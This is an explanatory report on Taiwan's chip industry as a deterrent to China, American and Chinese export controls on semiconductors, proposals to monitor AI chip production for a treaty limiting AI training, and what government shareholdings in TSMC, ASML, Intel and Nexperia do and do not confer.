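China needs Taiwan's chips but is trying to reduce that dependence. China lags in advanced chipmaking, and losing Taiwan's cutting-edge production could seriously undermine its ambitions, according to Vision of Humanity. However, Sherry Hsiao reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries. Hsiao takes this as a sign that Beijing already expects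 to build its AI industry without Taiwan.

For now, China depends on chips made in Taiwan. Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes, shipped more accelerators in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026, and China needs Taiwanese chips for far more than AI. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China loses almost three times as large a share of its GDP as the United States does. This dependence will weaken if SMIC and other Chinese foundries catch up.

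War would almost certainly interrupt the supply. The case is harder if a blockade forces Taiwan to surrender with its fabs undamaged. China could then hope that foreign suppliers would keep serving TSMC, because their own countries would still want its chips. McKinney and a colleague, Peter Harris, proposed in 2021 that Taiwan rule this out by threatening to destroy its chipmaking machines if China invaded. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying them would cost the world $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage, and that the threat deters only if China has no hope of getting working fabs.

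Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC's foreign suppliers already provide this protection. They write that if TSMC could make its chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have more reason to invade, because it could take the fabs and use them. They call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers overlapped their shields.

Their argument works well against an invasion but is less certain if Taiwan surrenders. Governments that cut off a Chinese-controlled TSMC would also cut off their own companies' best source of chips. Bloomberg expects that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan even after a peaceful unification. Beijing could still gamble that some governments would prefer to keep buying the chips.

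The prospect of losing Taiwan's chips might not deter Beijing from war. Communist Party leaders wanted Taiwan long before it made advanced chips, and they have tied the party's legitimacy to getting it. McCallion argues that they might accept enormous economic losses if unification otherwise seemed out of reach. Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a government can choose war despite the economic harm.

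McKinney answers that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because the expected costs have always exceeded the benefits. Chips can add to those costs without being the main consideration. Pham and Scholten add that some kinds of trade deter better than others. Russia could sell its oil and gas to new buyers after 2022, but China could not find another supplier for EUV machines. In their statistical study, they found that trade in goods that countries cannot replace still deters conflict.

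These replies show that dependence on Taiwan's chips has some deterrent effect, but probably a small one. A Chinese leader planning an invasion would already have to accept the risk of defeat, a war with the United States and an 11% fall in GDP. Losing Taiwan's chips would make that prospect somewhat worse. McKinney also expects the shut-off threat to improve deterrence only slightly and admits that its effect is hard to measure.

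Economic estimates weaken the premise that other countries would fight for the chips. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the United States 3.2% of its GDP, and a war with China 6.6%. In economic terms alone, the country would therefore lose about twice as much by fighting, and the war could destroy the fabs it was meant to save. McCallion similarly argues that a war between two great powers would be far more expensive than any chip shortage.

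The comparison covers only a year, and Chinese control of the fabs could be permanent. The United States also has reasons besides chips to defend Taiwan. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth because Washington has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945, long before Taiwan had a chip industry. That is a good argument against treating chips as the main reason for American support, but this older interest makes intervention more likely. The possibility of American intervention can deter China even if China isn't certain of it. That possibility may have shrunk, since President Trump has questioned why the United States should defend Taiwan at all.

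### When denying chips becomes an advantage

The silicon shield argument depends on each country wanting to avoid the loss of Taiwan's chips. In a race, however, a country may accept a loss if its rival loses more. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, apply this reasoning to AI. American export controls keep many of the best Taiwanese-made accelerators out of China, while American companies rely on those accelerators for their lead. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to win a decisive advantage, they could find it attractive to cut off its chips.

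Suppose, for illustration, that American companies get 100 units of new computing power a year from Taiwan, while Chinese companies get 10 from Taiwan and 10 from Chinese fabs. If Taiwan's production stopped, China would lose half of its new supply and the United States would lose nearly all of its supply. China would go from adding a fifth as much computing power each year as the United States to adding more. American companies would still have their existing accelerators, so China would not catch up at once. If they had 500 units more than China, closing the gap would take 50 years at 10 units a year. An attack would help China much more if its own fabs were expanding quickly.

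Export controls affect this calculation in two ways, according to McKinney. By limiting the Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, they leave it with less to lose from a war. They also push China to develop substitutes, and if those efforts fail, taking Taiwan's fabs may look like the only way to catch up. Relaxing the controls would give China more to lose from a war, but it would also help Chinese AI companies, and Washington would have to weigh that against the risk of war.

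Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's fabs before 2030. China would gain less from an attack once that happened, so leaders considering one might prefer to act sooner. In that case, new American plants would raise the danger during construction, though they would reduce it in the long run.

Both researchers stress that politics remains Beijing's main consideration and that it is unclear whether Xi Jinping expects human-level AI soon. Chinese AI companies have since narrowed the gap with American ones. Hsiao writes that observers generally put the American lead at months rather than years, and cites the strong reception of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model in July 2026. A country only months behind has little reason to start a war to slow its rival. The danger would grow if the gap widened again and Chinese leaders saw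 no way to close it. Hsiao thinks the AI race has so far changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing.

### Could the shield pull the United States into a war?

If dependence on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a reason to intervene, it could also draw the country into a war it would otherwise avoid. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) worries that TSMC's investment in Arizona, which he compares to a "large bribe" for American protection, could increase that risk. Goldstein argues that chips cannot justify fighting a nuclear power close to its own coast.

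The National Interest's *The 'Silicon Shield' Is a Danger to Taiwan and America* argues that Taiwan relies on its Western customers to protect it instead of preparing to defend itself. McCallion also thinks belief in the shield has probably contributed to low defence spending. Domestic politics may explain as much of the low spending. Bloomberg notes that the opposition controls the legislature and has resisted larger defence budgets, and that many voters would rather spend the money on social programmes.

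The critics propose different remedies. McCallion advised Washington to ease tensions with Beijing and use the time to build fabs elsewhere. Hsiao wants American officials to use U.S. dependence on Taiwan as an argument for stability, both at home and in talks with Beijing. These policies are compatible, since neither requires the United States to promise to fight for the fabs.

### Do plants abroad weaken the shield?

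Taiwan's government tries to preserve the island's importance by keeping its newest technology at home. Its "N-2" rule requires TSMC's fabs abroad to use processes at least two generations behind those developed in Taiwan, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, which carries a CNBC report from January 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that when TSMC expanded its Arizona pledge in July, the government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan.

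The rule's effect depends on what counts as a generation. Arizona's 4 nm fab is two generations behind the 2 nm fabs in Taiwan, with 3 nm in between. TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2027, before A14 starts in Taiwan. Those chips will be two generations behind only if the government counts A16, an improved process between 2 nm and A14, as a separate generation.

So far the rule has constrained TSMC little, because the company wants to start each new process near its researchers anyway. Wendell Huang told CNBC that starting one involves moving hundreds of engineers between TSMC's Taiwanese sites. The rule would matter more if American customers persuaded TSMC to start a new process in Taiwan and the United States at the same time.

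A January 2026 report in Britain's Telegraph, summarised by 聯合新聞網, describes a dispute over whether chip plants abroad weaken Taiwan's protection. Some experts fear that the United States will have less reason to defend Taiwan once it can make its own advanced chips. Kharis Templeman, who studies Taiwan at the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, expects the opposite, arguing that countries with TSMC plants will care more about threats to the company. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) likewise describes the shield as becoming a network of shared interests.

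Both views could be right at different times. While the Arizona fabs need Taiwan's engineers, research and packaging, a war would disrupt them too, and each new American plant would add to what the United States could lose. Once Arizona could run without Taiwan, Washington could protect the plants without protecting the island. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expects the shield to stay strong until the end of the decade. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that American capacity is growing but will still be only about 10% of the world's total in 2030.

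New plants in Arizona would do little to reduce China's losses, because the United States would be very unlikely to let them supply China during a war. They mainly make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. If China also comes to need Taiwanese chips less, Taiwan will have to rely more on its own defences and on its partners' other reasons for supporting it.

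## How states use control of the chip supply chain

A government can cut off another country's supply of chips without a war if it has legal power over a company that the other country cannot replace. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence". They argued that global trade and finance run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it or shut some of them out.

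"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, uses SWIFT as one of its main cases. SWIFT is a Belgian company that carries the messages behind most international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Although SWIFT belongs to its member banks, the United States and the European Union could use it for surveillance and sanctions because banks depended on it and it could not risk breaking American or European law.

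The chip supply chain has several hubs of this kind. American export controls shut Chinese companies out of them. Some AI safety researchers want to use these hubs to gather information by counting accelerators as they leave the factory.

### How American law reaches a Taiwanese chip

Most export controls apply to goods that leave the country that made the law. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington control goods that have never been in the United States. There are several versions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists by American input, foreign plant, product and destination. The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences. For a chip, the rule works in four steps:

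1. The chip comes from a plant outside the United States.
2. Its maker used certain American technology or software, or a major piece of equipment that is itself a product of such technology. The chip need not contain any American part.
3. The chip is of a type that the particular version of the rule covers.
4. It is going to a country, company or use that this version covers.

If all four conditions hold, American export law applies to the chip, and even a seller based outside the United States may need a licence from BIS.

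Suppose Huawei orders an AI processor of its own design from TSMC, for delivery from Taiwan to China. Neither company is American, and the chip never passes through the United States. But TSMC's fabs use American machines, so the chip meets the second condition. The version of the rule that BIS aimed at Huawei in 2020 covers both the chip and the buyer, so TSMC needs an American licence to fill the order.

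In 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC part inside Huawei's 910B AI processor. Huawei says TSMC has made no chips for it since that rule took effect, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*. TSMC denied wrongdoing and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip matched the part. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or below to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024, as The Decoder's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of artificial intelligence chips to China* reports.

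TSMC has strong reasons to obey. It cannot run its fabs without American machines, and at the time it earned 71% of its revenue in North America and 11% in mainland China. A foreign company that sold mostly to China and used no American tools would have much weaker reasons to obey.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. These controls, the bureau's newest, took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on them until 19 January 2027.

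The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's pre-Blackwell H200 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops.

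The rule also affects what TSMC can make for Chinese designers. A foundry must presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below with enough transistors is a restricted data-centre chip. TSMC could previously overcome that presumption by checking a design's computing power and other characteristics, but it no longer can for many Chinese customers.

TSMC has therefore halted such orders unless the customer obtains an American licence, two unnamed people told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. These customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, as long as the chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Another source said that, despite the 2024 order, some Chinese AI chip designers had used TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations.

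Taiwan's government also put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, and it plans criminal penalties for breaking its chip export rules.

### Licences for Nvidia and AMD

Washington has loosened some controls while tightening others. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case. Its default had been to refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers, and the exports may not take foundry capacity away from American buyers.

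Nvidia has to send H200 chips bound for China through the United States for independent testing, where the government collects a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An earlier arrangement, for weaker chips, gave the government 15% of the revenue. Both arrangements make it harder to describe the controls as purely a security measure, because paying the government doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

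American officials approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Chinese government, which wants companies to use domestic processors, was less willing to let the chips in, and about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. The arrangement never covered its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

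China's reluctance shows a limit to weaponized interdependence. A US threat to withhold a chip works only as long as China would rather have the chip than build up its own suppliers.

### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objections

Congress is close to passing three more controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so the president could not allow them as he did sales of the H200. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require exported advanced chips to be trackable.

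The third, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines. China cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, but it buys many of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that SMIC relies on. The Netherlands already requires licences for the better DUV models. The Act would restrict most of the others, along with tools from other countries such as Japan.

The Senate's version of a US bill restricting China's access to chipmaking tools would give American diplomats 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they failed, and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security took a milder approach in December 2024,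 when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

The Dutch government accepts that some machines should not go to China but wants to make that decision itself. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that such controls "must happen on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch government aimed to stop the act from passing.

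ASML also stands to lose revenue from restrictions on its business in China, which it expects to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a complete ban on servicing machines there could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

Restricting servicing is probably a more powerful control than banning sales. China's two leading memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would affect them slowly. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Legislators have since softened this part of the bill, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. Much of the effect would therefore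 depend on how often the US government refused permission.

### China's leverage

China has the same kind of power over rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in many machines, including chipmaking tools. On 9 October 2025 it announced export controls that closely resembled American controls. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value.

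The US Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended restrictions on a blacklisted company to any company it owned at least half of, such as the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which has a Chinese parent. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In return, China suspended its October controls worldwide and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

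The exchange shows that China is not powerless against American control over chips. It also means that a government might give up a chip control for reasons unrelated to chips. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Why some safety researchers want production to stay concentrated

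Two works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, treat concentration as an opportunity. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett argues that governments have a much better chance of preventing the training of a dangerous model than of controlling its use afterwards, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a few can run the finished model.

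To enforce a limit on AI training, states would need to know where the chips are. Because few plants make high-end AI chips, inspectors could count new chips there and make sure each one went to a monitored data centre. Barnett thinks this would be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. If production spread to many more plants and suppliers, counting would become much harder, and the change would be difficult to reverse.

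Concentration also lets inspectors check one company's figures against another's. If Nvidia reported making a million new Rubin GPUs, the memory companies should have supplied eight million stacks of HBM. If they had supplied 8.8 million, inspectors would have to account for the extra 800,000, which is enough for another 100,000 GPUs. Some of the extra would be scrap or stock, and inspectors would need to ask only three memory companies about it.

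*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) turns this idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At half their top speed and 8-bit precision, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a small hidden cluster would make slow progress.

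The protection would weaken as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need 16 after just under six years at the slower rate, or after about 19 months at the faster one. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, though that would be harder to verify than chip production because researchers do not need a fab.

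Counting chips at the factory also doesn't show who ends up using them. TSMC presumably knew how many it had made of the dies later found in Huawei's processor, but it took an outside laboratory to discover where some of them had gone. The Chip Security Act is meant to help track where chips go. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now plans to require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its chips are.

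Barnett and Scher et al. both make a good case that concentrated production would make an agreement easier to verify, but that does not mean governments would reach one. Scher et al. write that the political will does not yet exist. They also concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and would create some openings for authoritarian control.

### Objections to relying on concentration

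A government that can count another country's chips can usually withhold them too. Current US controls serve to keep China behind, so China would have little reason to trust an inspection system based on the same laws. To avoid this problem, Scher and colleagues propose giving both countries seats on a governing council and letting each verify compliance independently. Today, by contrast, BIS writes the rules and China gets no advance notice of them.

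Most countries have even less say. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there can avoid them if they meet reporting conditions. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers from Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. Singapore and Israel belong to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip supply chains, so even friendly governments cannot count on easy access.

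Export controls can also burden companies that have nothing to do with China or AI. TSMC held some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). A source told Nikkei Asia that the 16 nm threshold covers chips for phones and other consumer electronics as well as data centres.

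Controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, 2026). The article argues that the MATCH Act would speed this up. Sales in China help pay for Western toolmakers' research. If ASML could not service its machines there, a Chinese lithography company might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

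Export controls explain only part of the rise in Chinese toolmakers' share. China was already subsidising its chip industry before the controls began and would have bought more domestic tools anyway. The controls have also slowed the industry down. Industry insiders put yields on advanced chips made with DUV machines at about 40%, half the usual level, and a Bernstein analyst thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot make their transistors much smaller with the tools they have. The controls will probably delay China's chip industry by several years but leave it much less dependent on other countries.

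The delay helps the United States in its competition with China. But a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would weaken an agreement to monitor chips, because foreign governments could not count the chips it made unless China let inspectors in. This is already partly true, since SMIC now makes Huawei's accelerators.

### Spreading the plants or spreading the authority

New fabs outside Taiwan would reduce the damage from a war or blockade there, but each would give inspectors another site to monitor. The added difficulty depends on who builds the fabs. When TSMC opens one in Arizona, inspectors can still compare its output with the same company's records. An independent foundry would have its own records, suppliers and customers for inspectors to check. A separate Chinese supply chain would also be outside American legal authority.

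| Arrangement | Risk from a crisis in Taiwan | Counting new chips | Legal authority over production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | High | Easiest | Taiwan and the United States |
| TSMC, with large plants in several countries | Lower | Slightly harder | Taiwan, the United States and the host countries |
| Several independent foundries | Lower | Harder | Host countries, and the United States while they use its tools |
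| A self-sufficient Chinese supply chain | Lower for China | Depends on China's consent | China |

Governments that want both secure supply and effective monitoring would therefore do best with a few large plants in several countries, run by companies that inspectors already know. TSMC's expansion is moving roughly in that direction. This arrangement would not address the complaint that Washington makes most of the decisions.

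Joint ownership might address that complaint. If several states owned the crucial companies or plants together, they could share information about output and help decide who gets the chips, and the number of plants could stay small enough to monitor. China might also have less reason to build a separate supply chain if it had a place in the shared one and believed the other owners could not take that place away.

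Owning shares in TSMC would not by itself give a state secure access to chips. The United States can stop TSMC from filling Huawei's orders without owning any of the company, because TSMC's fabs use American machines. If a group of states bought half of TSMC, the company would still need American licences to supply customers such as Huawei. The United States would also have to agree to limit its use of export controls, and that agreement might be much harder to obtain than the shares.

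## What owning shares in a chip company does and does not give

A share normally gives its owner a claim on part of a company's profit and a vote on some of its decisions. Governments that consider buying shares in chip companies usually want more, such as a veto over where the company builds, a right to buy some of its chips, or legal authority over its plants. Each of these five powers can belong to a different party, so a government may pay a lot for shares without getting the power it wanted.

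### The five powers

A government that owns 10% of a company has a claim to 10% of its profits and assets, as CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains, though most deals are more complicated. The government receives cash only from dividends or from selling its shares.

Voting shares usually carry one vote each. Their owners elect the board of directors and vote on mergers and charter changes. Managers, not shareholders, decide which customer gets wafers next month. Non-voting shares pay dividends, and a company can sell them to raise money without giving up any control.

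A shareholder can get a veto by owning a blocking minority, a holding too small to command the company but large enough to stop major decisions. In Germany, for example, changing a company's charter takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so anyone who casts more than a quarter can prevent it. The holding can be smaller if other shareholders don't vote. If a decision needs a majority m, and a fraction t of all shares takes part in the vote, a shareholder can block it with anything above

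b = (1 − m) × t

If a decision needs 75% of the votes cast and 60% of shares are voted, a blocking minority is 15% of the company's shares. It can block only decisions that need a 75% majority, so it gives no say over prices or how wafers are allocated.

A golden share gives a government a veto over specified decisions, even if it owns no other shares. The US government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, and can use it to stop production from moving abroad. EU governments have less freedom to hold golden shares. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Dutch state's special shares in its former telephone and postal monopolies broke the rules on free movement of capital. A Dutch golden share in ASML would need a strong security justification.

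A shareholder that wants the right to buy a company's output needs a separate contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, the only American producer of rare earths, for a stake that could reach 15%. It also signed long-term agreements to buy all the magnets from the company's new factory, according to OMFIF's *How chips factor into a de facto US sovereign wealth fund* (2025).

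Legal authority belongs to governments, mainly those of the countries where a company has its head office and plants. The United States also has authority over many foreign fabs because they use American machines. A government with this authority can restrict how the owners use the other four powers.

### Who owns TSMC, ASML and Nvidia

Taiwan's government has sold most of the shares it took when TSMC was founded. Its National Development Fund has a seat on the board and now owns 6.38% of the company, the latter figure according to TrendForce's *U.S. Eyes TSMC Stake* (2025). The Straits Times reported in December 2026 that foreign investors own about 68%, the lowest proportion since 2005. They include Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's state investor Temasek, which both bought their shares on the open market.

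ASML's largest shareholders are American fund managers, chiefly Capital Group and BlackRock, and the Dutch state owns none of it. ASML also has an unusual takeover defence that lets an independent foundation buy enough special shares to cast about as many votes as all the ordinary shareholders together. A group of governments that bought 60% of the ordinary shares could therefore have only about 30% of the votes.

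Nvidia's largest shareholders, Vanguard and BlackRock, together own roughly a sixth of the company. Jensen Huang owns between 3% and 4%, so his influence comes much more from being chief executive and founder than from his votes.

Foreigners own most of TSMC, but they don't set its policy because they don't act together. If a campaign to change a company's strategy cost $10 million and raised the company's value by $5 billion, an investor with a 0.1% stake would gain only $5 million from running it, so it would leave the campaign to someone else. The big fund managers also own shares in nearly every large company and rarely propose a strategy for any of them.

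Investors who dislike a company's prospects usually sell. Foreign funds have been selling TSMC shares, partly because of American chip curbs and the scandal at Nvidia. TSMC makes up more than 15% of the main index of emerging-market shares, but many funds are not allowed to put more than 10% of their money into one stock, whatever they think of the company.

The nationality of these investors gives their governments no control either. The US government cannot tell an American pension fund how to vote its TSMC shares. Taiwan's government can keep TSMC's newest processes on the island by law, and would have that power without its 6.38% stake. The Dutch government owns no shares in ASML but decides whether the company may export a machine.

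A group of governments that bought 20% of TSMC and voted together would have over three times the votes of Taiwan's own fund. It could probably win board seats and block some mergers, but it could not overrule Taiwanese or American export rules.

### Nexperia

Even full ownership of a company may be worth little when governments dispute control of it, as the case of Nexperia shows. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI accelerators. The Chinese company Wingtech bought all of it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

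The first outside pressure came from the United States, which owned no part of Nexperia. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that the company might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, kept his job, according to court papers reported in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, against the chip maker Nexperia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the decision to improper transfers of assets, money and technology to a foreign entity by the company's chief executive. The order let the ministry block or reverse Nexperia's decisions (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker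 Nexperia to Chinese Owner*), although the state had bought no shares in the company.

Separately, some of Nexperia's managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with company disputes. In October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares remain the property of Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding, which has only lost its voting majority for the duration of the case. The court left Yuching one share so it could still attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

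China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The ban was effective because those sites package most of the chips that Nexperia makes in Europe, according to Bits&Chips' *Wingtech demands restoration of Nexperia ownership*. Carmakers around the world began to run short of chips. China lifted the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place.

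By then Nexperia had split in two. The Dutch head office still owned five Chinese subsidiaries but had lost control of them, including important packaging plants. It removed them from its accounts and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The Dutch side accuses the Chinese units of misusing company seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese side replaced the wafers that the Dutch side had stopped sending. Its top executive said it had begun mass production on larger wafers within 11 months, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

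The dispute has moved to the courts of both countries. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation, saying there were valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia had been run. Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control. The Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, and on 2 November it barred the sale or dilution of Nexperia's shares. The next day Nexperia announced that it was suing Wingtech in the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Wingtech puts the claim at $2 billion.

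On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber allowed the court-appointed officials who run Nexperia to look for outside investors, and it ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. It accuses the officials of expropriation, saying they want outsiders to take a controlling stake in everything except the Chinese business. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its ownership.

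The court has not yet found that Zhang mismanaged the company, so it is too early to say whether he or the Dutch managers were right. But the officials are refusing to return control partly because they think export controls and other policies in several major countries might prevent Nexperia from continuing to operate under Wingtech, so Wingtech may not get its votes back even if the investigation clears Zhang.

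Wingtech bought the right to the profits and all the votes, but still lost control when a court in the host country intervened. The Dutch head office, in turn, lost control of the plants in Dongguan. Wingtech now controls the Chinese plants, while court-appointed officials run the European and Southeast Asian parts of the company.

### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average price of $20.47. The $8.9 billion came from grants it had awarded but not yet paid out. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August sets out the terms. The Commerce Department received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed. Another 158.7 million went into escrow with a third party, and Intel releases them as it receives payments under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

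The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, but it may vote as it likes on anything that would breach its agreement with Intel, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Even then, it has less than a tenth of the votes and would need other shareholders' support to win.

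The agreement also gives the government a warrant, the right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each until August 2030. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. OMFIF compares this to a "poison pill" that discourages Intel from giving up manufacturing. At the closing price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, using the warrant would save the government $42.54 a share, or about $10.2 billion, at the expense of other shareholders.

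The warrant's penalty is largest when Intel's share price is high. If the price fell below $20, the warrant would be worth little or nothing, just when Intel's directors would be most tempted to sell the foundry. A contract with a fixed penalty, or a golden share with a veto over the sale, would deter them more reliably.

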